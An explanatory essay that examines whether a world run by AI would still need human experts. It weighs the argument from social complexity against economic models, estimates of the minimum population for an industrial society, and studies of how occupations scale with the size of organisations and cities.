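# Would an AI-run world still need human experts? The argument from social complexity and the chimpanzee comparison

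## The argument and what it would have to show

Industrial societies depend on a great many trained people, such as electrical engineers, surgeons, air traffic controllers and the technicians who keep chip factories running. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing part of their work. Economists and people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether a society in which AI did most of this work would still need human experts.

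One argument that an AI-run world would still need human experts is that complex societies need many specialists, and a society run by AI would presumably be at least as complex as today's. Complex societies do need a lot of skilled work, but that does not show how many humans would be needed to do it.

### The argument in steps

The complexity of a society is the number of different, interdependent functions that someone or something must carry out in it. For example, a hospital depends on the power grid, the grid on the crews who repair transformers, and the crews on whoever makes the copper wire.

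An expert is a worker, human or AI, who can do work that takes a person years of training to learn. The economist David Autor (2024) contrasts air traffic controllers with crossing guards in the United States. Controllers train for years and earned a median of $132,250 in 2022, while crossing guards, who need no formal training in most states, earned $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards, but not the reverse. Skilled work is the work that experts do, whether they are human or AI. An AI-run world is one in which AI systems do the planning and most of the skilled work.

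The definition of an expert includes AI on purpose. If only humans could count, the claim that a complex society needs experts would already contain the conclusion. With the terms fixed, the argument runs:

1. Running a more complex society takes more skilled work.
2. Today that work takes many trained humans.
3. An AI-run world will be at least as complex as today's society.
4. So an AI-run world will need many human experts.

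This argument is a reconstruction, though parts of it have been published. A pseudonymous social-media post, *Do societies have a population-size limit on technological progress?*, claims that more complex societies need more experts, and raises the concern that progress will stop once the population stops growing. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports a guess by the science-fiction writer Charles Stross that present technology requires between 100 million and one billion people.

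The closest match to the argument as a whole comes from the philosopher Magnus Vinding, and *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) sets out his case and answers it. Vinding holds that human power comes from millions of people cooperating and drawing on a great deal of unwritten know-how, so AI systems would gain more from trading with human society than from damaging it. Sotala finds this plausible for an early period, but thinks a growing community of AIs may end up trading only with one another. Their dispute is about who holds the know-how at the outset, and it leaves open whether complexity creates a lasting demand for human professionals.

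The assumption that an AI-run world will be as complex as today's is debatable, since such a world might drop some functions altogether. But even if the assumption is true, the conclusion does not follow.

### Three senses of "needed"

Human experts are technically needed when production fails without them. The electricity grid is a present-day example. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants, replace the parts that break and manufacture the replacements. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge of how to make new ones is in engineers' heads. If those people vanished tomorrow, the AI systems would soon stop working.

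A second sense is commercial. Human experts are "employed", as the word is used here, when hiring them pays, even if AI could do the same job. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. People still earn wages because computing power is scarce and each worker saves some of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, cite an estimate that hiring people for visual tasks computers can already do will remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. An inspector of machine parts, for example, might keep a job for this reason.

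People can also choose to keep human experts even when machines could do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators would still come to watch sprinters if a machine could outrun them all, because they come for human struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the phrase "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society reserves for humans although machines could do them, and give priests and judges as examples.

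Social complexity bears directly only on the technical sense of "need". A small, simple community may want a human judge as much as a large, complex one does, and a firm that hires people because they are cheaper is responding to relative costs, not complexity. Reading "need" in the conclusion as "employ" or "want" makes the claim easier to believe, but the premises no longer support it.

Restrepo uses "bottleneck" in a technical sense that is easy to misread. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work grows too or its value rises without limit. He lists producing energy and maintaining infrastructure among the likely bottlenecks. The term applies to the work, whoever does it, so an economy may need electrical engineering without needing human electrical engineers.

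### Total work and the human share

The gap in the argument fits in one line:

human experts = human share × total expert work

Total expert work here means the number of full-time human experts needed to do all the skilled work. The human share is the fraction of that work that only humans can do or that is left to them.

Suppose a country has 10 million experts, all of them human. If its expert work grows tenfold, to the equivalent of 100 million experts, while the human share falls to 1%, 1 million human experts remain, a tenth of the original number. If the human share fell only to 10%, the number would stay at 10 million. With a share of 1%, the total work would have to grow a hundredfold to keep 10 million human experts employed.

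By definition, humans do less than half of the skilled work in an AI-run world. A society that starts with only human experts must therefore more than double its total expert work to keep as many of them as before. It might do so, but the premises are about the total amount of expert work, or about the present, when the human share is still large, while the conclusion depends on the human share later. Restrepo accepts the premise about today but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped now, but that in the economy he models, their stopping would hardly matter.

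A common reply to the argument compares humans in an AI-run world to chimpanzees in ours. Human society is far more complex than any group of chimpanzees, yet it employs no chimpanzees as professionals. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to this comparison altogether, arguing that the step from having neither science nor cumulative technology to having both can happen only once.

The jump from a larger total to a larger number of humans also appears in the current debate about jobs. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects a similar effect in professional work. As AI makes legal and financial services cheaper, he predicts, the market for them will expand, and so will the number of people who provide them. Angelo (2026) reports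 the forecast in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* but raises some doubts, noting, for instance, that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

Slok may be right about demand, but more demand for legal work means more demand for lawyers only if lawyers do the extra work. In Jevons's case, the new engines still burned coal. Arachne Mag's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* quotes the essayist David Oks in support of the optimistic view, but Oks himself writes that demand can absorb the gains in efficiency "as long as humans are complementary to the production process", meaning that more output must require more human work alongside the machines. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, also expects far more knowledge work. But in the passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Levie pictures AI spending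 most of its effort on things nobody does today, such as reviewing contracts that would otherwise have gone unread. The total amount of work could grow as he expects even if humans did almost none of it.

### What would rescue the argument

To close the gap, there would have to be skilled work that only humans can do, and the amount of it would have to grow with complexity. If the amount were fixed, a complex society would need no more human experts than a simple one, and complexity would not explain why experts were needed. The work would have to be skilled because an AI could also need workers who are not experts, such as the people Cotra and Lee discuss in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* who follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece.

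Korinek and Suh's model makes the condition more exact. They break human work into very small tasks and rank these by the computing power a machine needs to perform each one. They call this the complexity of a task, which is different from the complexity of a society. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially over time. Whether they can eventually do all human work then depends on whether task complexity has an upper limit.

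Suppose task complexity has no upper limit. In the scenario that Korinek and Suh call business as usual, the fraction of tasks above a complexity threshold I is I^(−λ), where a smaller λ means a thicker tail of very demanding tasks. If machines can do every task below the threshold, and the threshold grows at a rate g, the fraction that only humans can do shrinks at the rate λg but never reaches zero. If every task also takes the same amount of work and humans do only what machines cannot, the number of human experts is proportional to total expert work multiplied by this fraction. When total expert work grows at a rate n, the number of experts therefore changes at the rate n − λg. For example, if the human-only fraction halves every ten years, total expert work has to more than double every ten years for the number of experts to rise.

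Korinek and Suh hold the number of workers constant, follow wages instead, and get a parallel result. Wages rise forever if the tail is thick enough and eventually collapse if it is too thin. So even an endless supply of tasks that only humans can do is not enough to keep wages from collapsing. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the same scenario as one that always contains tasks "that only humans can perform or that we choose not to automate". Only the first half of that phrase supports the argument from complexity, because the second half is about what people want.

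If the ranking does have a top, the threshold passes it at some date. Korinek and Suh put that date 20 years away in one scenario and five in another, following the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AI able to do everything humans can. From then on the human-only fraction is zero, so no human-only work remains, however complex the society. Their reason for expecting a top is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. This is a good reason to doubt that human-only work can go on forever, but it doesn't settle when the work runs out.

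The model also raises a problem for the link between social complexity and the need for human experts. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations, when broken down into small tasks, only recombine old ones. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides on a goal, drafts a text, reads the result, judges it and perhaps tries again, all of which people did before the job existed. If that holds generally, a society can add thousands of functions without adding any task that is harder for a machine. The total amount of skilled work would grow, but that would be no reason to expect the human share of it to grow.

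On the other side, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that firms will be slower to replace entry-level employees with AI, and will care more about human oversight, when the work calls for context and judgement. That may be true, but the hypothesis is about complex tasks, and a society can become more complex by adding many routine ones.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) holds that science will need human experts to make complex trade-offs and set ethical boundaries. Setting boundaries looks more like work people will want to keep than work machines must fail at. Checking AI is a better candidate for work that only humans can do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that AI systems which verify one another may share the same errors, and concludes that society must retain people able to audit them independently. More AI work would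 mean more to audit. But with one human auditor for every thousand AI experts, humans would make up only about 0.1% of experts, and expert work would have to grow about a thousandfold before there were as many auditors as there are experts today. The paper proposes a strategic reserve of experts who stay in practice on simulators, and such a reserve need not grow in proportion to the amount of AI work.

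*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), flatly denies that such work exists. It claims that for a superintelligence, "almost no problems benefit from including humans in the mix." It cites evidence that teams of a human and an AI now play worse chess than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI does by itself. Two narrow fields are too little evidence for a claim about almost all problems, but they do show that adding a human expert can lower the quality of the work. Anyone who expects human experts to remain technically needed has to account for that.

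The limited supply of people is a further problem for any candidate for human-only work, including auditing. If human-only work grew in proportion to complexity, an AI-run world could become only as complex as its human experts could support, and whoever ran it would have a strong motive to find a substitute for them. Restrepo's main result follows the same logic. If an essential task were left to people alone, it would stand still while the rest of the economy expanded, so machines eventually take over that task too. He can conclude this because he assumes that AI can do all work. The argument from complexity works only if that assumption is false for work that multiplies as society grows more complex.

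## How many people it takes to maintain an industrial society

The argument from complexity relies on the claim that skilled work today takes many trained humans. A few writers have estimated how many people a modern economy needs in total, usually when considering Mars colonies or falling birth rates.

### Estimates of the minimum

Stross (2010), in *Insufficient Data*, estimated that the minimum number of people needed to maintain present technology is between 100 million and one billion. He doubted that a space colony could survive on its own, because its residents would have to do all the specialised work behind the supplies they had previously received from Earth. The upper limit, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. He left out the rest of China because most of its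 people still farmed and, in his view, contributed nothing to the industrial system.

The lower limit of 100 million people is a judgement supported by examples. Civil aviation alone may need half a million people. Others have to extract and process raw materials, from crude oil to rare metals such as yttrium, and universities have to train replacements for all of them. Designing and building a space suit takes hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, but no airline crew could do that for an airliner. These examples make the lower limit plausible, but they don't add up to it. If half of the 100 million worked, it would take a hundred sectors the size of aviation to employ them all.

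The economist Tyler Cowen guessed in a reply on Marginal Revolution that people in a world of one billion, most of them from today's rich countries, would be about 15% poorer than they are now. They would lose suppliers of raw materials and have to spread the fixed costs of production over fewer customers. He thought a smaller world with today's mix of rich and poor would need far more than a billion people to stay even that well off. On Cowen's view, an industrial society gets gradually poorer as it shrinks, and there is no particular population at which it stops working.

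Fifteen years later, the economist John Quiggin (posting as John Q, 2025) drew on economic history in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*. In the second half of the twentieth century, the member countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich industrial economies, made nearly everything a modern economy needs, apart from some raw materials bought elsewhere. Their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980, so Quiggin concludes that one billion people must be enough.

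He then made a second calculation for the United States:

- The country has about 400 million people, and trade accounts for only about 20% of its output.
- Perhaps another 100 million people abroad produce the goods that it imports.
- Those people need goods and services too, and supplying them might occupy a further 100 million in their own countries.

That makes 600 million people who produce their own food and manufactures, most of the world's information technology and a steady flow of innovation.

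The first figure is generous, since the United States had about 325 million people in 2018. The second is less certain, because the 20% measures the value of trade, and where wages are low, it can take many more people to produce goods of a given value. The value of an import is also a poor guide to whether an economy can do without it, because a missing cheap component can stop a whole production line. Still, Quiggin only set out to show that a billion people would be enough, and his estimate could be wrong by several hundred million without changing that conclusion.

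Neither of Quiggin's calculations shows that a smaller population would fail. For evidence that it would, Handmer (2018), in *How to Industrialize Mars*, asked which countries can make nearly all of the most advanced machines, from container ships to computers, within their own borders. He concluded that this takes a population in the hundreds of millions. Cuba, with 11 million people and strong reasons to become self-sufficient, has not managed it, and Australia, with 22 million by his count, is not close.

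But Handmer also lists Germany, with 82 million people, and South Korea, with 51 million, among the countries that have nearly every industry, though both are well below his estimate. He points out that they have large industrial neighbours, which may be why he gives them little weight. The countries that fall short are also hard to interpret, because Cuba is poor as well as small, and Australia has little reason to make what it can easily import. The comparison suggests that ten or twenty million people are too few with present methods, but it doesn't show whether 50 million would be enough.

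### Replacing 500 specialists

Stross gives one example that can be worked through in numbers. Suppose an industry needs 500 people with a particular skill, and each of them works for 25 years. Then 20 retire every year, and 20 newcomers have to replace them. If training takes five years, 100 people are in training at any time. More generally:

people in training = specialists × (years of training ÷ years of career)

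If careers lasted 40 years, the same niche would need only 12 or 13 entrants a year and about 63 people in training. More trainees are needed when training takes longer. If it took ten years and careers lasted 25, there would have to be 200 trainees for every 500 specialists. Stross also allows for dropouts. If one trainee in five left before finishing, 25 would have to start each year to produce 20 specialists.

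The trainees need teachers. With one teacher for every ten students, the original niche needs ten teachers, who will eventually need replacing too. This brings the total to 610 people, a modest increase over the 500 who do the work.

The 610 specialists, trainees and teachers need food, houses, transport and medical care, and so do their children and parents. If these 610 make up a tenth of working-age adults, and the rest do jobs such as farming, building, driving and nursing, the niche requires 6,100 working-age adults. One of Quiggin's readers estimated that with long lives and 1.5 children per woman, about 45% of a population would be between 20 and 65. The total population would then be about 13,600, of whom the 500 specialists are less than 4%.

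On these assumptions, Stross's 100 million people would support about 7,400 niches of 500 specialists each. That number may be close to what a modern economy needs, or it may be several times too high or too low. It also depends heavily on the assumption that a tenth of working-age adults are specialists, trainees or teachers. If the share were a fifth, 50 million people could support the same number of niches.

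### Which people the total includes

A figure such as 100 million includes experts, who are probably a minority, and other workers, whose jobs take weeks or months to learn. It also includes children, retired people and others who cannot work, a group often as large as the other two combined. A large population also provides customers, who may belong to any of these groups.

Customers matter because of fixed costs. Suppose a factory needs 5,000 workers however little it makes. It would take a tenth of the workforce in a society with 50,000 workers, but one in ten thousand in a society with 50 million. The economists Geruso and Spears give the example of public transport, which cannot run without enough riders. They also cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn on the American baby boomers. As that generation reached middle age, each 1% increase in the market for a type of drug led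 to about 4% more new drugs of that type.

In medicine, a large population also gives specialists enough practice. *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell, 2010) took up Stross's question, and one reader guessed that fewer than a thousand people would be enough, about as many as it takes to run the engineering and mathematics departments of a small university. Another reader objected that modern countries have two to four doctors per thousand people. Even with several times as many doctors, a community of a thousand would perform only the most common operations often enough for anyone to become competent at them. A third reader thought it took about two million people to support a modern medical school. None of these readers explained their numbers, but the point about practice does not depend on them.

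Much of this total is needed only because the workers are human. People grow up before they can work, usually live on after they stop, and need food, homes, schools and doctors throughout. Each new specialist also has to learn the skill from the beginning, whereas a trained AI system can be copied. Some of aviation's half million are also there because people want to travel.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, offers a rough way to see how large this human part can be. He asked how many people could survive on Mars if help from Earth stopped, and compared the work that survival requires with the time the settlers have for it. He assumed that about a quarter of them would be too young, too old or otherwise unable to work, and put the time available for work at 31.25% of all the hours the settlers live, or about seven and a half hours a day per person.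 Work includes cooking and looking after babies. The settlement survives if

sum over all activities of (r ÷ nᵃ) < 0.3125 × T

In this condition, r is the number of hours a year a person living alone would have to spend on an activity, n is the number of settlers, and T is the number of hours in a year. The exponent a describes how easily people can share the results of the activity. If a is 0.5, for example, each of a hundred settlers has to spend only a tenth as long on the activity as a person living alone. Sharing makes survival easier as the group grows, and in Salotti's calculation the condition holds once there are more than 110 people.

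Salotti's figure of 110 people is nearly a million times smaller than Stross's lower limit, mainly because Salotti asked about survival with as few industries as possible, while Stross asked about keeping all of today's technology. Salotti calls his result a rough estimate. His division of work is more useful here than the total. A person alone on Mars would spend most of their time on industrial tasks, but in a settlement of 110, half of the work is social, including child care, health care and cultural events. Some of this social work would remain if machines replaced the settlers, because it also includes organising the work and making decisions. But much of the other half goes into producing air, water and food, which machines would not need in the same way.

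An economy run by AI would still have mines, power plants and chip factories, perhaps more than today. But it would need schools, nurseries and most farms only if there were humans to support, whether as workers or for their own sake.

### How far the number could fall

Every estimate depends on what the society is supposed to keep doing. Stross asked about maintaining technology, while the 600 million people in Quiggin's calculation also improve it. A society could maintain its existing technology with fewer researchers. According to Geruso and Spears, a large population helps most with improvement, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. They argue that if half of a population of one billion worked on innovation, those people would still produce fewer new ideas than a tenth of a population of ten billion.

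But maintenance also takes some invention. Ores run out, crop diseases change, and a part may need a material that is no longer available. One of Farrell's readers said that settlers would constantly have to adapt what their documents describe to what they have available. Farrell adds that small populations may lose skills because learners copy their teachers imperfectly, as some anthropologists think happened in Tasmania. A society could safely stop trying to improve its aircraft, but it would still need some people who can solve new problems with them.

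A smaller society could also make fewer kinds of things. With one model of tractor instead of fifty, it would need fewer designers, production lines and stocks of spare parts. It would still need someone to make tyres, bearings and engine oil, so the number of workers would fall faster than the number of kinds of work. Another of Farrell's readers suggested that training professionals more broadly would let it manage with only modest losses in quality.

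Stross is sceptical about simplification. Cars, telephones and airliners have become more complicated partly because they have become safer and cheaper to run, so simpler versions would use more fuel or kill more people. He also thinks that a society that depends on just-in-time deliveries cannot give them up without large losses elsewhere. He seems right about a society that wants to keep exactly today's standard of living, but one fighting to survive might accept worse cars.

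Luisa Rodriguez examined what would happen if half of humanity died while buildings, roads and power lines remained intact. Rodriguez thought the four billion survivors would probably keep power, water and industrial farming going in at least some regions. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted agreed, though some expected civilisation to collapse because modern supply chains are efficient but fragile. One expert reported a hypothesis that the economy would fail if 40% of people died or stopped working, but Rodriguez found no written source for it.

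Even if the 40% figure is right, it does not contradict Quiggin's estimate. Losing 40% of eight billion people would leave 4.8 billion, eight times the 600 million he thinks could run a modern economy. The economy would fail because particular jobs and places suddenly lost people before others could take over. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, explains that such a loss can do disproportionate damage because skills and equipment are useful only in combination. A nuclear engineer, for example, may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A society that shrank over centuries could close some plants and retrain people. Surviving a sudden shock may therefore take many more people than keeping a well-arranged economy going.

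Survivors could also turn to simpler technology. In a rough draft on recovery, Rodriguez describes cars that run on gas from heated wood, as many did in wartime Europe, and radios that prisoners of war built from razor blades and pencils. With basic tools and good knowledge of crops, one farm worker could feed five other people. Some materials and parts would be harder to replace. Rubber grows only in the tropics, and the first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, so survivors would be better off salvaging old ones.

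These substitutes reduce the number of people a society needs by lowering its level of technology, whereas Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain the current level. Estimates of recovery times show how large the difference is. If a collapse destroyed industry and farming, Rodriguez's best guess is that industry would take between 100 and 3,700 years to return, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong and has since become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation. Hanson thinks a hundred survivors living close together might be enough for humanity to regain its present population and productivity within 20,000 years, but nobody in this literature expects a group that small to keep a chip factory running.

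### What the figures support

The claim that an industrial society today needs many humans is well supported. No country of a few million people makes everything it uses, and even South Korea and Germany rely on trade. Handmer estimates that Iceland, with 350,000 people, would fall back to eighteenth-century living standards within a few years if imports stopped. An industrial society needs enough workers as well as know-how. Handmer argues that a thousand very skilled people could probably make any one product that a modern society uses, but could not make all of its products faster than they wore out.

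The numerical estimates are much weaker. Stross and Cowen were guessing, Quiggin's calculation uses round figures, and Handmer relies on a few dozen countries that differ in much more than size. None of them lists the functions of a modern economy and works out the smallest team that could perform each, which a real estimate would require. Tens of millions of people seems a reasonable minimum with today's methods, though the true figure could be several hundred million. The number of experts among them is even less certain.

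Quiggin thinks the minimum number of people might rise if society became more complex, as the argument from complexity assumes. But the minimum also depends on how much work machines do. One of his readers believes that better automation and small-scale manufacturing could support an advanced civilisation of 500,000 to one million people. Handmer hopes that a million could eventually be enough on Mars, after 50 to 100 years of building and with each person producing about a hundred times as much as today. He does not expect full automation, because he thinks some mixture of people and machines will always be the most efficient. But on his figures, a society could keep all its industries with 99% fewer people to run them.

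## How the number of specialists grows with size and complexity

The argument from complexity assumes that a more complex society takes more skilled work to run. This is hard to test on whole societies because no country keeps a list of all the functions it depends on. Researchers have instead compared large and small agencies, companies and cities, and have followed one country's workforce as its economy changed.

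### Kinds of job in organisations

Yang, Holehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Function Diversity and Specialization*, compared 125 US federal agencies, 2,397 US universities, 422 US metropolitan areas and 3,191 records of Norwegian companies, and added 47 observations of single-celled microbes for contrast. They define a function as a kind of task that one member of a system can perform, and function diversity as the number of distinct functions in the system. They counted occupations in agencies, companies and cities, using official job classifications. They counted academic programmes in universities and different proteins in microbes.

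Everywhere except in cities, function diversity followed a power law:

D = cN^β

Here D is the number of distinct functions, N is the size of the system (employees, for example), and c is a constant. The exponent β describes how fast D grows with N. If β were 1, doubling the size would double the number of functions. All the exponents found were well below 1, so growth was sublinear, meaning that doubling the size less than doubled the number of functions.

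| System | Exponent β | Functions after a hundredfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes | 0.35 | 5 times as many |
| Norwegian companies | 0.46 | 8 times as many |
| US federal agencies | 0.50 | 10 times as many |
| US universities, associate level | 0.52 | 11 times as many |
| US universities, bachelor level and above | 0.57 | 14 times as many |

These figures measure the number of different occupations, not the number of experts. If an agency with 100 employees has 20 occupations, the formula with β = 0.5 predicts 200 occupations for an agency with 10,000 employees. The average occupation would then have 50 people instead of 5. We can't tell from this how many of the 10,000 are experts, because an occupation that takes a week to learn counts as much as surgery.

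The formula describes how an agency's size and its number of kinds of job vary together, and it can't be used to work out how many people an extra function requires. With β = 0.5, an agency with twice as many kinds of job has four times as many employees, but this is mostly because large agencies have a lot of the same work to do. Nurses and medical officers are the most common occupations in Veterans Affairs, the department that runs hospitals for former soldiers, and it needs them in proportion to its patients. If it added a toxicologist, it would have one more kind of job and one more employee.

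Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people join a system one at a time. Each newcomer either starts a new function, with probability p, or joins an existing one. If p is inversely proportional to the number of functions already present, because a larger range of functions is more likely to include whatever the system needs next, D grows as the square root of N, as it does in the agencies. If p is instead inversely proportional to the total number of people, D grows only with the logarithm of N, as it does in cities. The model fits well but leaves out functions that disappear, such as the work of switchboard operators, and they acknowledge that it does not capture what causes new functions to emerge. It also treats a large agency as a later stage of a small one, although most of the data compare different agencies at one time.

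### Occupations in cities

Logarithmic growth is slower than any power law once a system is large enough. By Yang and colleagues' figures, each doubling of a city's working population adds about 89 occupations, whether the city grows from 100,000 workers to 200,000 or from five million to ten million. At the average growth rate of American urban areas in 2019, a city would gain roughly one new occupation a year.

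In an earlier study, *Professional diversity and the productivity of cities*, Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn (2012) found much faster growth in the same kind of data. They also saw the number of occupations level off in large cities, but they attributed this to the official list of occupations, which capped the count at 811 even at its finest level. When they repeated the analysis with coarser versions of the list, each count levelled off at its own ceiling. They used the shift in these ceilings to estimate that an infinitely detailed list would show a power law with an exponent of 0.84. With that exponent, a city with twice as many workers has about 79% more occupations (the paper gives about 85%).

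Taken literally, their formula implies tens of thousands of occupations in a metropolitan area with ten million workers. This extrapolates far beyond the official list, though people describing their jobs in their own words have given thousands of titles. How fast occupations multiply in cities therefore depends a good deal on how finely one divides them. On both accounts, the number of occupations grows more slowly than city size, but a city a hundred times larger would have 48 times as many occupations on one account and only about 590 more on the other.

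Neither result necessarily applies to a whole society. A town without a neurosurgeon sends its patients to a larger city, so it depends on neurosurgery even though neurosurgeons aren't among the occupations counted there. Agencies and companies likewise buy electricity, food and software from outside. A self-sufficient society would have to perform all of these functions itself, and a small one might need many more kinds of jobs for its size than a town or an agency does.

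### Lawyers and managers

Some experts are needed mainly because other people have to deal with one another. In *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) studied regulators, workers whose main role is to coordinate others or settle their conflicts, such as managers and lawyers. They start from the fact that the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950. If a fixed fraction of pairs come into conflict and each regulator can handle a fixed number of conflicts, the number of regulators needed grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Dividing people into departments prevents many of these conflicts, and in the model the number of regulators needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of people.

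The data fit this picture fairly well. The number of lawyers in US cities grows with an exponent of 1.28, so a city with ten times as many workers has about 19 times as many lawyers. The number of managers grows more slowly than the size of the organisation, with exponents from 0.72 in South Korean companies to 0.94 in US federal agencies. An organisation ten times the size has between five and nine times as many managers.

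Lawyers are the best evidence for the premise in these studies, because they are experts and their numbers grow faster than the population. But the exponent relates the number of lawyers to a city's size, not its complexity, and lawyers in large cities may serve clients who live elsewhere. The share of lawyers also did not rise steadily as the United States grew. Lawyers and judges made up 0.29% of American workers in 1910 and only 0.35% in 1970, partly because licensing rules limited entry to the profession. The share then doubled by 2000, as the restrictions loosened and new laws on civil rights, the environment and consumer protection created more legal work.

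To separate complexity from size, Yang, Kempes and colleagues also tested occupational diversity, and found that organisations with more diverse occupations tend to have more managers than their size predicts. The correlation was 0.59 across industries and 0.20 across federal agencies, so diversity accounts for about 35% of the variation in manager numbers not explained by size in industries, and about 4% in agencies.

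This is the most direct evidence for the premise, but the measure of diversity weakens it. Yang and colleagues used an index that peaks when all the occupations in an organisation are equally common, and they scaled it so that the maximum is the same however many occupations there are. An industry with 20 equally common occupations therefore scores higher than one with 200 in which most people are drivers. Part of the correlation may also be arithmetic, since an industry made up almost entirely of drivers has little room for managers. The result supports the idea that varied work needs more coordination, but it doesn't show how many coordinators each additional function needs.

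### A century of professional work

Comparisons between places don't capture changes in technology over time. *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor* (Carollo, Cohen and Huang, 2025) counts the job titles that Americans gave census takers in their own words between 1860 and 1940. After spelling variants were merged, there were about 800 titles in 1860 and more than 6,000 in 1940. The number of titles grew more than sevenfold while the population grew a little more than fourfold, from 30 million to 130 million. This is the opposite of what the comparisons between agencies of different sizes would suggest. Part of the increase comes from counting only titles with at least 100 holders nationwide, because more titles reach that threshold in a larger population. But new machines and larger firms also created kinds of work that no town of any size had in 1860.

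More specialised work was not always more skilled. Clothing workers in the nineteenth century often called themselves glove makers or shirt makers, which suggests that they made the whole article. By 1940 many were cutters, pressers or finishers, who did only one stage of the work. Carollo and colleagues define a specialised job as one with fewer tasks, and say that it need not take more expertise. A society can therefore add new kinds of job while shortening the training for some of them.

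The share of professionals is a better guide to expertise. According to census figures, professional and technical workers made up 4.4% of American employment in 1910 and 23.3% in 2000. Their number grew about 18-fold, from 1.7 million to 30.2 million, while total employment a little more than tripled. The number of engineers rose from 74,000 to nearly 2.3 million, and the number of accountants from 39,000 to 1.8 million. Factories, power grids and telephone networks needed engineers, and larger businesses with more complicated taxes needed accountants. This is strong evidence that complexity and skilled work rise together in a society run by people.

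The professional share exaggerates the increase, because many experts in 1910 were not professionals. Machinists and toolmakers also took years to train, and craft workers and foremen fell slightly as a share of employment, from 10.9% to 9.8%. Adding them to the professionals gives 15.3% in 1910 and 33.1% in 2000, so the combined share roughly doubled instead of growing fivefold. Complexity is also only one reason for the growth, since a richer society may employ more nurses and teachers simply because it can afford them. Health insurance and higher incomes let people buy more medical care, and children stayed in school longer, which required more teachers.

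Technology could reduce the number of people in an occupation even as the work grew. Clerical workers rose from 5.2% of employment in 1910 to 19.3% in 1980 as organisations produced more records and letters. Their share then fell to 17.4% by 2000 as computers took over some of the typing and bookkeeping.

Telecommunications is a clearer case of an industry that came to do more with fewer people. A 2019 analysis by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that mobile networks produced about nine times as much in 2018 as in 2000, measured by the value of their services adjusted for price changes, while the output of wired networks (telephone and cable) fell slightly. Hours worked fell by more than 40% in both. By 2017 telephone calls brought in only about 12% of wired networks' revenue, and most of the rest came from internet access, television and other services.

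The decline has continued. The employment index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* fell 55%, from 164.8 in 2001 to 73.7 in 2025. Output per hour, reported in the agency's *Labor Productivity for Information*, was about four times as high in 2024 as in 2000. If the average worker's hours stayed about the same, the industry as a whole roughly doubled its output with less than half the staff.

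Between 2002 and 2016, the share of workers whom the agency classes as skilled, including managers and engineers, rose from 29% to 33% in wired networks and from 28% to 38% in mobile ones. But total employment fell by about a third, so the number of skilled workers fell by roughly a fifth. The rising share therefore does not show that the industry needed more experts.

Some of the work probably moved to companies that make network equipment and software, whose employees are not included in these figures. Telecommunications is also only one industry, and the share of professionals in the American economy as a whole rose. But it shows that an industry can provide more complex services without employing more experts, even while people still run it.

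### When small populations lose skills

Anthropologists have also asked how large a population has to be to keep its technology. By the time Europeans reached Tasmania, the sea had separated it from mainland Australia for thousands of years, and its people had the simplest set of tools on record for any society of that time. According to a summary by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, which Farrell quotes, the Tasmanians had gradually lost some of their ancestors' tools and had never developed others that appeared only 150 kilometres to the north, on the mainland.

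The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how isolation could have led to the loss. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. A large group has more learners and so a better chance of an exceptional one. If learners' results follow a standard distribution for extreme values, the average skill changes in each generation by

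s × (ln N + 0.58) − L

Whether a skill declines in a group depends on how many people learn from one another, how far a typical learner falls short, and how much learners' results vary. If the typical shortfall is seven times as large as the variation, the group needs about 620 people to avoid decline. If it is eight times as large, the group needs about 1,700. A small population can therefore keep its simple techniques and lose its difficult ones.

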